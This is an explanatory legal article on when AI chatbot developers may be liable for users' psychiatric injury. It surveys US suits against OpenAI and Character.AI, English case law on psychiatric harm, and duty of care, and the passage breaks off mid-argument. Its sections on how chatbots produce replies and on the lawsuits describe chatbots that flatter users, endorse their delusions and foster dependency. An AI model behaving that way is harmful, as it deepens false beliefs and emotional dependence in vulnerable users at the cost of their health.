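# Legal liability for psychiatric injury caused by AI chatbots

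## The claims being made and the law they rely on

Legal liability for psychiatric injury caused by AI chatbots concerns when a company must compensate people whom its chatbot's replies made mentally ill, or the families of users who died. Psychiatric injury means a mental illness for which courts may award damages, as opposed to distress or grief. The usual defendant is the developer, the company that trains the underlying model or builds the chatbot on top of it.

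The lawsuits are recent and mostly American. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son (Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). Character.AI is a service that lets people chat with invented or celebrity characters. Other families and former users have since sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They rely mostly on legal theories that courts developed for cars, medicines and careless professionals, and it is unsettled how well those theories fit chatbots. English law (the law of England and Wales) shares many of the American concepts but limits claims for mental illness more strictly.

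### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next word fragment is. The program picks one of the likelier fragments, adds it to the text and calculates again, repeating this a few hundred times for a two-hundred-word reply. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

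No employee writes a chatbot's reply, and ordinarily none reads it before the user does. Staff influence replies in advance, across many conversations, by choosing the training material, writing standing instructions that precede every conversation, setting up automatic filters and deciding which tests a model must pass before release. A claimant who wants to blame someone for a particular sentence therefore has to look to those decisions.

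Training has two broad stages. The developer first adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts ordinary text well. People (or other models standing in for them) then compare possible replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Some developers also use signals from the public, such as the thumbs-up button. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training for approval can make a model sycophantic even if no one at the company wants that. A sycophantic model agrees with and flatters users at the expense of the truth or of their interests.

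Long conversations can make the problem worse. With each new message, the program feeds the conversation so far back into the model, up to a size limit, though the model does not learn from the user as they talk. Suppose a man becomes convinced that his neighbours are sending him coded signals, and the chatbot goes along with it. After two weeks, the text that the model has to continue contains many pages in which both sides treat the signals as real, and a reply that does the same fits that text well. The developer's standing instructions are by then a tiny part of the text. A memory feature stores notes about the user and inserts them into later conversations, so the belief may carry over even if he starts a new chat.

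The plaintiffs' lawyers in California base their case on ChatGPT's design. In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they allege that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push towards ever longer exchanges and availability at all hours. These features show how a chatbot could strengthen a false belief, but they do not prove that OpenAI intended this or should have foreseen it. They also do not settle whether a particular user was already falling ill and went looking for a listener who would agree.

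### Three legal routes

Claimants have three main ways of turning such a story into a legal claim.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who sues | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the claimant a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care; that failure caused a foreseeable injury of a kind the law compensates | The injured person or, after a death, the estate and certain relatives | Damages |
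| Strict product liability | The chatbot is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The injured person or, after a death, the estate and certain relatives | Damages |
| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers or traded unfairly; a private claimant usually has to show a resulting loss as well | Public authorities, and in some cases consumers | Orders to stop, financial penalties, refunds, sometimes damages |

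Negligence concerns the company's conduct, so the court looks at what the company knew, what tests it ran and what precautions it chose not to take. However careless the company was, the claim fails unless it owed the claimant a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care.

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the producer was careless. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 treats a product as defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The American suits allege a failure to warn and a design defect, meaning a flaw in how OpenAI planned the product that is present in every copy. In practice, strict liability overlaps with negligence, since some American courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

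Consumer protection law mainly governs how a company sells its product, so a regulator can act on a false promise of safety without showing that the product made anyone ill. For the same reason, the law is less useful to someone who did become ill. Under California's unfair competition statute, for example, a private plaintiff can recover money the company wrongly took and obtain an order against the practice, but cannot get damages for the illness.

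Plaintiffs rarely rely on only one of these claims. The memorandum lists strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practice in all eight of the suits it describes. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, singles out one of those suits, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, as a guide to the new product theories. Pleading every claim is sensible when the law is uncertain, because the negligence claim survives if a judge rejects the strict liability claim on the ground that a chatbot is not a product.

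If the injured person dies, their estate can pursue the claim they would have had, and close relatives can sue for their own losses from the death. American lawyers call the first a survival action and the second a wrongful death action. English law allows similar claims under the Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934 and the Fatal Accidents Act 1976 respectively. A relative who becomes mentally ill because of the death needs a separate claim to recover damages for that illness.

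### What each stage of a lawsuit settles

News reports tend not to distinguish between the stages of a case. A civil case begins with the claimant's written allegations, called the complaint in the United States and the particulars of claim in England. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on an American law blog, warns that the plaintiffs' memorandum is "a partisan presentation". The memorandum is also hasty. It gives one dead man's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another, and it lists a wrongful death claim for two plaintiffs who are alive.

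The defendant can respond that the law gives no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. This objection is called a demurrer in California state courts, a motion to dismiss in American federal courts, and an application to strike out the claim in England. The judge assumes that the facts are as the claimant alleges. The Los Angeles Superior Court made a ruling of this type in *Social Media Cases* (2023), an earlier group of suits against social media companies. A judge who lets a claim proceed past this point has decided that the legal theory is arguable or sound, but no one has yet decided whether a chatbot harmed anyone.

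Next the parties exchange evidence (discovery in America, disclosure in England). This is often the first time claimants see a company's internal tests and warnings, but it is expensive. The lawyers in the eight Californian suits expected to question at least 20 of the company's people, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, on the ground that the evidence leaves no issue that needs a trial.

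A court finds the facts only at trial, normally by asking whether the claimant's version is more likely than not to be true. An American jury gives a verdict, while in England a judge sitting alone almost always decides an injury claim and gives reasons. The loser may appeal, and only the appeal courts' rulings on points of law bind other judges.

Most cases settle before trial, meaning that the company agrees to pay and the claimant drops the suit. Companies usually settle without admitting fault, and often on confidential terms. Character.AI agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Those settlements are some evidence of what the company was willing to pay to avoid a trial, but they do not establish that its chatbot caused a death.

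### The litigation in late 2026

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) lists 13 product liability suits against AI companies as of 7 November 2025: eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven of the OpenAI suits on 6 November. Tech Justice Law Project describes the plaintiffs in those seven as families of people who died by suicide and survivors of delusional disorders, some of whom report involuntary commitment to hospital, lost professional reputation and debt. The eighth is the Raine family's suit over the death of their 16-year-old son. Five of the eight suits concern deaths, and two of the people who died were under 18.

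On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco granted a petition to coordinate the Californian suits, which by then numbered twelve. They became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the proceeding brings actions from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties before one court. Coordination spares witnesses from repeating their evidence in each case and lowers the risk of contradictory rulings. The claims remain separate, and each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury and its cause. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Judge Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over, which postponed further argument over whether the complaints were legally sound.

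The defendants in the coordinated suits are several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The eight suits in the original petition all concern GPT-4o, a model since superseded, and harm in or after April 2025. A trial would therefore examine OpenAI's decisions about one model at one time, and a win for the plaintiffs would not automatically make the company liable for harm involving later models.

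*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 further complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law on the public's behalf. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (KSBY, 2026) reports that California's attorney general filed another in November. The five private complaints are a proposed class action about children's data and four suits by or for individuals. With those four, Tech Justice Law and its partners have filed sixteen suits against OpenAI in Californian state courts. Tech Justice Law's press release on three of these suits (2026) describes the death by suicide of Mathias Habib, aged 15, and the alleged psychoses of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. The group expects the three cases to join No. 5431.

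Character.AI's position is different because it may run out of money. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*. The company reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million. An American bankruptcy ordinarily halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and people with unpaid claims must share what is left with its other creditors. The other defendants in the Character.AI suits, Google and the two founders, therefore matter more to any family that has not settled.

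October and November 2026 accounts of the litigation report complaints, settlements and a bankruptcy, but no verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, which covers the San Francisco proceeding, presents OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

English lawyers have been following the American cases. *Four Landmark Cases on AI Chatbot Harm to Children and the Vulnerable*, by the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street, bases its discussion of responsibility on American litigation, including Garcia's. Claimants from abroad may also try to sue in the American courts. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

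### Four example claimants

The real complaints mix several kinds of harm, and their facts are in dispute. Each legal rule's effect is easier to see with four invented claimants. All four live in England, and the chatbot is a general-purpose one run by the company that trained the model.

1. An adult with no psychiatric history talks to the chatbot for hours a day over several weeks and develops a delusional disorder, an illness whose main feature is a fixed false belief. The chatbot repeatedly endorsed the belief. Hill and Works allege psychoses that developed over months of conversation, and three of the plaintiffs from November 2025 allege delusional disorders.

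2. A teenage user confides in the chatbot and later dies by suicide. The claim now belongs to the estate and the family. The Habib and Raine suits are of this type, as is the suit over the death of Amaurie Lacey, aged 17.

3. That teenager's parent opens the account after the death, reads the conversations and becomes ill with a depression that a psychiatrist would diagnose. The parent never used the chatbot and was not present at the death. The claim here is for the parent's own illness, separately from anything the family recovers for the loss of the child.

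4. A user comes to depend on the chatbot, sleeps badly, drops friends and is miserable when the service is down, but has no illness that a psychiatrist would diagnose. A possible American parallel is the complaint that Paul Hebert filed in May 2026. Tech Observer reports that it includes claims for emotional distress and differs from the suits that mainly allege psychosis, although Hebert also alleges documented psychological harm, which may put him in a stronger position than the user imagined here.

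## Which mental harms English law compensates, and for whom

Each of the example claimants must show that they have a mental illness before an English judge considers how carefully the developer behaved, because negligence law does not compensate unhappiness. The rules are much stricter for people who fall ill over someone else's death or injury than for people whom the defendant harmed directly.

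### Illness and distress

The English threshold for compensation is a recognised psychiatric illness, meaning a condition that psychiatrists would diagnose and that the claimant proves by expert evidence. The phrase goes back to *Hinz v Berry* (1970), which the UK Supreme Court recounts in *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the leading modern judgment. In *Hinz*, a car left the road and ran into a family's picnic, and the claimant saw it kill her husband and injure her children. A psychiatrist told the court that she had a "recognisable psychiatric illness", and Lord Denning adopted the expression as the threshold. English courts award nothing for grief or sorrow at a death, but they do compensate an illness that the death causes.

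In *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1982), the claimant was at home when a collision two miles away killed one of her children and injured her husband and other children. About two hours later she saw the survivors in hospital, still covered in dirt and oil. She later suffered from depression, poor sleep, memory lapses and a persistent twitch near her left eye. The House of Lords (the highest British court until 2009) allowed her claim. Lord Bridge, one of the judges, said that such a claimant must show "a positive psychiatric illness", not merely grief, distress or another normal emotion.

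Requiring a diagnosable illness can produce harsh results. Suppose two men each spend a miserable winter talking to a chatbot and stop seeing their friends. One meets the criteria for a depressive illness, so his damages can cover his suffering and lost wages. The other suffers nearly as much but gets nothing because he falls just short of a diagnosis.

Parliament has made exceptions for victims of harassment, unlawful discrimination or misuse of their personal data, who can recover damages for distress alone if they prove the wrong.

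### How a claimant proves an illness

The claimant normally relies on a psychiatrist, who interviews the claimant, reads their medical records and writes a report for the court. In a chatbot case, the psychiatrist would also want the conversation logs, since they show what the claimant believed and when. The defendant often instructs its own psychiatrist. Both experts owe their first duty to the court, whoever is paying them, and if they disagree, the judge decides whose opinion is more convincing.

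Psychiatrists mostly work from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD, which set out the symptoms of each disorder and often how long they must last. Diagnosis still requires judgment. In *Sutherland v Hatton* (2002), a case on stress at work usually called *Hatton*, the Court of Appeal said that a doctor can compare a damaged body with a healthy one, but that there is probably no such thing as perfect mental health. A psychiatrist therefore has to assume some average level of functioning and decide whether the patient is far enough below it.

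### Why courts insist on an illness

In *McLoughlin*, Lord Wilberforce listed four arguments against wide liability for what lawyers then called nervous shock: claims would multiply, some of them fraudulent; defendants would pay out of proportion to their fault; difficult evidence would lengthen trials; and Parliament should make any extension. Lord Steyn added in 1998 that acute grief is hard to distinguish from psychiatric illness, and that the prospect of compensation might unconsciously slow a patient's recovery.

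These arguments are not equally strong. The concern about slow recovery applies to whiplash as much as to depression, and in 2024 the majority of the UK Supreme Court gave significant weight only to the burden on defendants. That burden matters for chatbots because a single careless change to a model can affect every user within days. If distress were enough for a claim, such a change could expose a developer to an enormous number of small claims. Even the academic critics of the present threshold accept that claimants should have to show some minimum level of harm.

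Judges still take mental illness seriously. In *Hatton*, the Court of Appeal fully accepted that psychiatric illness can be more debilitating than physical injury, as doctors and specialist lawyers had told the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform.

### Delusions, dependence and relapse

"AI psychosis" is a press term, and neither manual has a diagnosis of that name. Psychosis itself is a loss of contact with reality that occurs in several illnesses, so a claimant needs a psychiatrist to say which one they have. The likeliest candidates are:

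- Delusional disorder, in which the person may otherwise function fairly normally. The DSM requires the delusions to have lasted at least a month, while the ICD typically expects three.
- Brief psychotic disorder, a DSM diagnosis for an episode that lasts between a day and a month and ends in full recovery.
- A manic episode with psychotic features, usually as part of bipolar disorder. A user who barely sleeps for a week and announces a world-changing discovery may fit this better than delusional disorder.
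- Schizophrenia, which involves a wider range of symptoms and generally lasts longer.

Any of these diagnoses would satisfy the threshold. The old diagnosis of *folie à deux*, in which one person takes on another's delusion, fits poorly because it requires a second person who is deluded. The choice of diagnosis matters later in the case, since a developer will find it easier to blame heredity for schizophrenia than for a short episode that ended when the conversations did.

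Many false beliefs are not delusions. Suppose a flattering chatbot persuades an accountant that he has found a new law of physics. He spends his savings on a patent lawyer, then drops the idea, embarrassed, when a physicist shows him the mistake. A delusion typically survives such evidence. He has lost money and perhaps his reputation, but he has not suffered a psychiatric injury.

It is harder to show that emotional dependence meets the threshold. The ICD recognises addictive disorders involving gambling and gaming, but has no entry for attachment to a chatbot. A claimant would do better to rely on the effects of the dependence. Someone who has stopped working and washing may have a depressive illness. A milder case might count as an adjustment disorder, in which an excessive reaction to a stressful event or change interferes with ordinary life. Experts are likely to disagree most about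 such cases, because poor sleep, fewer friends and low mood can be signs of a disorder or of an unhappy few months.

English law compensates the worsening of an existing illness. In *Page v Smith* (1995), a car crash revived a condition that the claimant had suffered from for 20 years, and the House of Lords allowed him to recover damages. A woman whose bipolar disorder has been stable for six years could therefore claim for a relapse that began after a chatbot encouraged her to stop taking her medicine. She would have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the relapse, and she would receive damages only for the harm the relapse added.

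### The Hillsborough relatives

The rules about who can claim come largely from lawsuits over the Hillsborough disaster. On 15 April 1989, the police let too many spectators into two pens at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield. The crush injured over 400 people and killed 95, a toll that later rose to 97. The Chief Constable admitted negligence towards the dead and injured. Relatives then sued over their own psychiatric illnesses, and ten of them took their cases to the House of Lords, then the highest court, in *Alcock and Others v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991).

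All ten claimants lost their cases. Brian Harrison watched the crush from another stand, knowing that both his brothers were in the pens. The judges were willing to presume a close tie of love and affection between a parent and child, but not between brothers, and he had not proved one. Mr and Mrs Copoc had lost their son, so their relationship was close enough, but they had seen the disaster on live television, which did not show the suffering of recognisable individuals. Robert Alcock had been at the ground and identified his brother-in-law's bruised body in the mortuary at about midnight. The judges held that such visits came too late to be part of the disaster's aftermath.

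Lord Oliver explained the result by distinguishing a participant in the events from a "passive and unwilling witness" of injury to others. Lawyers now call them primary and secondary victims. To claim, a secondary victim needed a close tie with the person killed, injured or endangered, and had to have been present at the accident or its immediate aftermath. They also had to have perceived it directly, so hearing the news from someone else was not enough.

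### Physical danger

*Page v Smith* shows how much better a primary victim's position is than a secondary victim's. Mr Page was driving at 30 miles an hour when Mr Smith turned across his path. Nobody was physically injured, but the shock reactivated Mr Page's chronic fatigue syndrome, probably permanently, and the trial judge awarded him £162,153. A majority of the House of Lords held that, since Mr Smith could have foreseen some personal injury to the other driver, Mr Page did not have to show that mental illness was foreseeable. The decision was immediately controversial. The Law Gazette pointed out that, of the three judges who had also sat in *Alcock*, two wanted to keep similar restrictions for primary victims too.

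Police officers who had been on duty at Hillsborough had no close ties with the dead, so they sought compensation on grounds that avoided the *Alcock* restrictions. In *White and Others v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police and Others* (1998), also reported as *Frost*, they argued before the House of Lords that the Chief Constable owed them an employer's duty of care, and that those who had helped the injured were rescuers and so primary victims. The majority rejected both arguments and limited primary victims to people who were in physical danger or believed that they were. Lord Hoffmann thought the public would find it wrong to compensate police officers when the bereaved had received nothing. Lord Griffiths agreed that employment made no difference, but would have allowed the rescuers' claims.

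### *Paul* and the need for an accident

The three claims in *Paul* concerned deaths that doctors had allegedly failed to prevent. Two girls aged 12 and 9 were shopping with their father when he collapsed from a heart attack, 14 months after a hospital had failed to diagnose his heart disease. The parents of a seven-year-old saw the unsuccessful attempts to revive her at school. A mother came home to find her 20-year-old daughter dead, and then found a voicemail recording of her last breaths. No one disputed that the claimants had recognised psychiatric illnesses or that they were close relatives.

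The UK Supreme Court dismissed all three claims by six to one because none of the claimants had witnessed an accident. The majority defined an accident as an unexpected and unintended event that injures someone, or puts them at risk, by violent external means. This definition covers a car crash but not a heart attack.

The majority gave three main reasons for treating accidents differently from illnesses. First, an accident happens at a definite time and place, so it is usually clear who was there, whereas death from an illness may take hours or weeks. Second, seeing a relative in an accident is likely to be traumatic, while a death from disease may be violent or peaceful. Third, if a mother and her child are nearly run over together, no court could sensibly separate her fear for herself, for which she can recover damages, from her fear for the child. That difficulty does not arise when she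 watches the child die of a disease.

The judges also held that a doctor takes responsibility for the patient's health, but not for protecting the family from the experience of watching the patient die.

The decision made one thing easier for claimants. Lower courts had begun to require a "sudden shock" and an event that was "horrifying" by objective standards, and the majority abolished both requirements. After *Paul*, a secondary victim has to prove:

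1. a recognised psychiatric illness, of a kind the defendant could have foreseen in a person of ordinary resilience;
2. a close tie of love and affection with the person killed, injured or endangered;
3. an accident that the defendant's negligence caused;
4. presence at the accident or its immediate aftermath;
5. direct perception of it, by sight or hearing.

### Where a chatbot user fits

A user who develops a delusional disorder is not a secondary victim, because nobody else has been hurt, so the list above does not apply. *Paul* also slightly strengthens such a user's claim. The majority said that mental harm has no special rules of its own, apart from the need for a recognised illness. It traced the restrictions on witnesses to an older principle that one person generally cannot recover for the effects of another's death or injury. That principle does not cover the user, who is claiming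 for the effects of their own dealings with the defendant.

It is less clear that the user is a primary victim. *White* limits that category to people in physical danger, and typing to a chatbot does not usually put someone in physical danger. *Page v Smith* could help a user whom the chatbot encouraged to stop eating or to take a dangerous drug, since physical injury would then be foreseeable. This is uncertain, though, because in 2007 the House of Lords refused to extend *Page* to a man who became depressed on learning that his past exposure to asbestos might later make him ill.

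English courts have long allowed claims by people who became ill through a relationship with the defendant, even if they were never in physical danger and never witnessed an accident, though *White* read literally might rule those claims out. The main authority is *Hatton*, which concerned two schoolteachers, an administrative assistant and a factory worker who had all had to stop work because of stress-related psychiatric illness. The employers won three of the four appeals on the facts, not because the employees were a type of victim who could not claim. The House of Lords reversed one of those three results in 2004.

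The Court of Appeal held that the special restrictions on secondary victims do not apply to illness caused by the stress of a person's own work. It relied on Lord Hoffmann's remark in *White* that those restrictions were "plainly never intended to apply to all cases of psychiatric injury". The judgment puts employees in the same group as clients who become ill because their solicitor mishandled a case. Primary victims who have no contract like theirs and face no physical danger could also be included, if their circumstances are "akin" to those of people with such a contract. A chatbot user's lawyer would rely heavily on that passage.

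Stress at work is the closer analogy because in both cases the illness builds up over weeks of dealings between two parties rather than resulting from a single event, and there are often warning signs that the defendant could have acted on. According to *Hatton*, no job is dangerous to mental health in itself, and harm results from the interaction between a particular person and their job. A developer could make a similar argument about a chatbot that most people use without becoming ill.

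The later case of *Donachie v The Chief Constable of the Greater Manchester Police* (2004) gives some further support. An officer had a stroke after the stress of repeatedly returning to a suspect's car to deal with a faulty tracking device. The Court of Appeal treated him as a primary victim although he had witnessed no accident. But he had a physical injury, so the case is less useful to someone whose only injury is mental.

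*Hatton* gives users a basis for a claim, but they may still lose. An employee wins only if the signs of impending illness were plain enough that any reasonable employer would have realised it should act. The judgment discusses a social work manager, Mr Walker, who had two breakdowns. His employer was not liable for the first, which it could not have foreseen, but was liable for the second, because he had returned to work on a promise of extra help that he never received. By the same reasoning, a user who tells the chatbot that they have just left a psychiatric hospital has a stronger case than one who shows no sign of trouble before a breakdown.

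Later cases confirm how demanding this is. Employment Law Worldview's *UK High Court gives useful recap on liability for stress-induced psychiatric illness* (2015) describes a store manager's 2015 claim against the retailer B&Q. The company accepted that he was ill and that his work had caused it, but he still had to show that the illness was a foreseeable result of something the company did wrong. *Hartman* was a group of six appeals decided in 2005. Personnel Today's *Hartman v South Essex Mental Health and Community Care NHS Trust* reports that the court warned against treating the *Hatton* guidance like a statute. In one of the appeals, the court refused to treat the employer as knowing what an employee had disclosed in confidence. A chatbot developer might similarly argue that it does not know what users type, since staff do not ordinarily read it. That argument is weaker if its software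 scans the messages for signs of crisis.

The analogy is limited because an employer clearly owes its staff a duty, while the courts have yet to settle whether a developer owes one to its users. An employer also knows its employees personally. Employees may be unable to afford to leave, whereas users can stop using a chatbot unless they have become too ill to want to.

### The parent who reads the conversations

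The bereaved parent appears to be a secondary victim. A parent's love for a child satisfies the requirement of a close tie, and a depression that a psychiatrist would diagnose meets the threshold for harm. The other requirements are harder to meet. Suicide is violent, but the teenager acted deliberately, so it is hard to call the death an unintended event. The parent was not there, and reading the messages days later is much further removed from the death than the hospital visit in *McLoughlin*, which Lord Wilberforce described as at the margin of what the law could allow.

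The parent's lawyer could argue that reading the conversations is different from hearing news of a death. The alleged wrong consists of words, and a parent who opens the account reads exactly what the child read, whereas most bystanders see only part of an accident. Lord Wilberforce left open whether some equivalent of sight or hearing might be enough, but his example was simultaneous television, and a parent reads a transcript after the event. The mother in *Paul* lost even though she had heard her daughter's dying breaths on a voicemail, which gave her a stronger claim to have perceived the death itself.

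The claim of the parent in the example would also fail under Lord Burrows's dissent in *Paul*. He would have treated the death as the relevant event, whether or not an accident caused it. The UK Supreme Court's official summary records his objection that the majority's approach excludes patients' relatives in virtually all cases of medical negligence. His approach would help a parent who was in the house and found the child within minutes, but the parent in the example learned of the death some other way.

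A parent has a better argument, which avoids the rules on secondary victims, if the developer sold parental controls and promised to alert the parent when the child seemed to be in danger. That parent has dealt with the company directly and relied on it, unlike the relatives in *Paul*, to whom the doctors had undertaken nothing. In *W v Essex County Council* (2000) the House of Lords refused to dismiss at an early stage a claim by foster parents who became ill after a boy the council had placed with them abused their children. It said that the categories of victim were still developing. The developer would answer, probably correctly, that the alerts exist to protect the child's safety and not the parent's mental health, but a judge could reasonably want to hear evidence before deciding. Without a direct promise of this kind, the parent's claim will probably fail.

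### Criticism and the courts' reply

Few lawyers defend these rules as logical. The Law Commission recommended changing them by statute in its 1998 report, *Liability for Psychiatric Illness*. It would have kept the requirements of a close tie and of foreseeable illness in a person of reasonable resilience, but dropped those of presence, direct perception and shock. It argued that the close tie requirement would by itself keep the number of claims down. The parent who reads the conversations would have had a good chance under that scheme, provided the developer owed a duty.

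Parliament never passed it. The Lord Chancellor told the UK Parliament in January 1999 that the government was still considering the report and would take account of *White*. Ten years later the government decided to leave the law to the courts. In *White*, however, Lord Steyn had said that judges should go "thus far and no further" and leave reform to Parliament. Lord Burrows, who had been the commissioner in charge of the 1998 report, thought that the government's answer released the courts from that restraint. His colleagues did not act on it. (The Law Commission returned to psychiatric harm in 2026, in proposals on product liability.)

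Academic critics disagree about the remedy, and *Hatton* summarises the two extremes. Nicholas Mullany and Peter Handford argued in 1993 that courts should treat mental and physical injury alike. Jane Stapleton argued in 1994 that the rules were so arbitrary that courts should stop awarding damages for psychiatric illness. In *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court* (2025), Matthew Leitch argued that earlier cases did not require the accident rule in *Paul*, and that the rule is less certain and less intelligible than the majority supposed. After a suicide, for example, a court would have to decide whether an act the person intended can be an accident from the family's perspective.

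The majority in *Paul* had already conceded much of this, accepting that a mother who learns of her child's death by telephone may become just as ill as one who saw it happen. But it reasoned that the law must draw a line somewhere unless every bereaved relative can sue, and that ordinary people can understand a line based on presence at an accident. Nobody in the case had asked the UK Supreme Court to abandon *Alcock*, and the court described removing the requirement of presence as a radical departure from settled law.

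That argument is persuasive about the need to limit which relatives can claim, but less so about where to set the limit when the defendant is a chatbot developer. The accident rule was made for cases such as car crashes and collapsing walls, where it at least allows some relatives to claim. A death that follows months of conversation will hardly ever involve an accident in the *Paul* sense, so the rule would exclude nearly every relative, including one who saw the death.

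### California's rules

California compensates a wider range of mental harm than England does, and a somewhat wider range of victims. A plaintiff there must prove serious emotional distress, meaning distress that a reasonable person could not cope with, but need not prove a diagnosed illness. Under *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992), a "direct victim" can recover if the defendant breached a duty that it had assumed towards the plaintiff, that the law imposed on it, or that arose from a relationship between them. A chatbot user would have to establish such a duty, and the reasoning is close to that in *Hatton*. Under *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a bystander must be closely related to the victim, be present at the event that causes the injury, and be aware at the time that it is injuring the victim. Unlike in England, the event need not be an accident. In *Ochoa v. Superior Court* (1985), a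 mother could sue after watching her sick son go without proper treatment in a juvenile detention centre. The California Supreme Court has also allowed a claim by a mother who heard her daughter's car crash over the telephone (*Downey v. City of Riverside*, 2024). A parent who discovers the conversations after the death would still fail as a bystander. Other states differ, and Florida, where Garcia sued, requires some physical impact on the plaintiff, with exceptions.

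### How the four claimants fare

The adult with a delusional disorder has a good chance of passing both tests. The disorder is in the diagnostic manuals, and the chat logs should help to show when it began. Courts would probably treat this claimant as harmed directly through a relationship with the defendant, as in *Hatton*, although no English appeal court has yet applied that reasoning to a chatbot. The claim would then depend on whether the developer owed a duty and whether the chatbot caused the illness.

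The estate of the teenager who died does not need a psychiatric diagnosis to show a recognised harm, because death is a physical injury. A diagnosed depression in the months before the death would count as a further injury, but fear and misery without an illness would not. The House of Lords applied this rule in *Hicks* (1992), another Hillsborough case, when it refused damages for the terror that two sisters felt before the crush killed them. Claims for a death also raise separate problems, chiefly that the teenager carried out the final act.

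The parent will probably lose the claim for their own depression, because there was no accident and the parent was not present at the death. The claim might survive only if the developer made an express promise to the parent and the parent relied on it.

The dependent user's claim fails at the first step because poor sleep and lost friendships are not an illness. If a psychiatrist later diagnosed depression or an adjustment disorder, this user would be in the same position as the adult with delusions. Without a diagnosis, the user may have a small claim in contract. English courts sometimes award modest sums for distress when a seller promised enjoyment or peace of mind and failed to provide it. A subscriber to a paid companion service would fit this rule better than someone using a general-purpose chatbot.

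## Whether a developer owes users a duty of care for their mental health

A negligence claim needs a duty of care, and no English appeal court has decided whether chatbot developers owe one for their users' mental health. A judge would have to reason from older cases about employers, bookmakers and the police.

### How English courts decide a new duty question

Most negligence cases involve no dispute about duty, because judges settled long ago that drivers owe a duty of care to other road users and doctors owe one to their patients. For new situations, lawyers used to cite a three-part test from *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). The harm had to be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties had to be close enough ("proximate"), and it had to be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. In that case, a company that had relied on audited accounts when it bought shares sued the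 auditors and lost.

In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that lawyers had misread *Caparo*. Police officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer in Huddersfield had knocked over Mrs Robinson, a frail 76-year-old passer-by. Lord Reed said that if a duty is already settled, judges should apply it without asking again whether it is fair. If none exists, they should start from the closest decided cases and extend the law only gradually and where doing so is fair. Mrs Robinson won because people who carelessly knock over a pedestrian have long been liable.

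A chatbot user's lawyer might start with *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which established that manufacturers owe consumers a duty of care. That duty mainly covers physical injury, so it suits the family of the teenager who died better than it suits the adult with delusions. The adult would rely more on *Hatton*, the case about stress at work, and on cases about careless words. In *Farrell v Avon Health Authority* (2001), a hospital wrongly told a father that his newborn son had died and gave him another baby's body to hold. He recovered damages for the resulting psychiatric illness, although he had never been in physical danger.

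The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed panel of legal experts, published its view of how judges would apply such cases to AI in July 2026. In this Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues cover only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Statement does not bind judges, but Burges Salmon, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have widely cited the panel's earlier statements on digital assets. (One of the firm's lawyers advised the drafters.)

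The UKJT divides the AI supply chain into data providers, foundation model developers, application developers and users. A foundation model developer trains a general-purpose model, and an application developer builds a specific tool on top of it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT thinks that the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The UKJT thinks a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model.

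That distinction gives little protection to a company that both trains the model and runs the chatbot, as in the four examples, because there is no customer in between who should have done the testing. The scan example also fits the adult with delusions fairly well, because someone who is losing touch with reality is less able to notice that the chatbot is wrong.

### The argument for a duty

The case for a duty has four premises:

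1. The developer created the danger by releasing a chatbot whose replies can make people ill.
2. Psychiatric harm to users was foreseeable.
3. The relationship between developer and user is close enough.
4. It would be fair to impose a duty.

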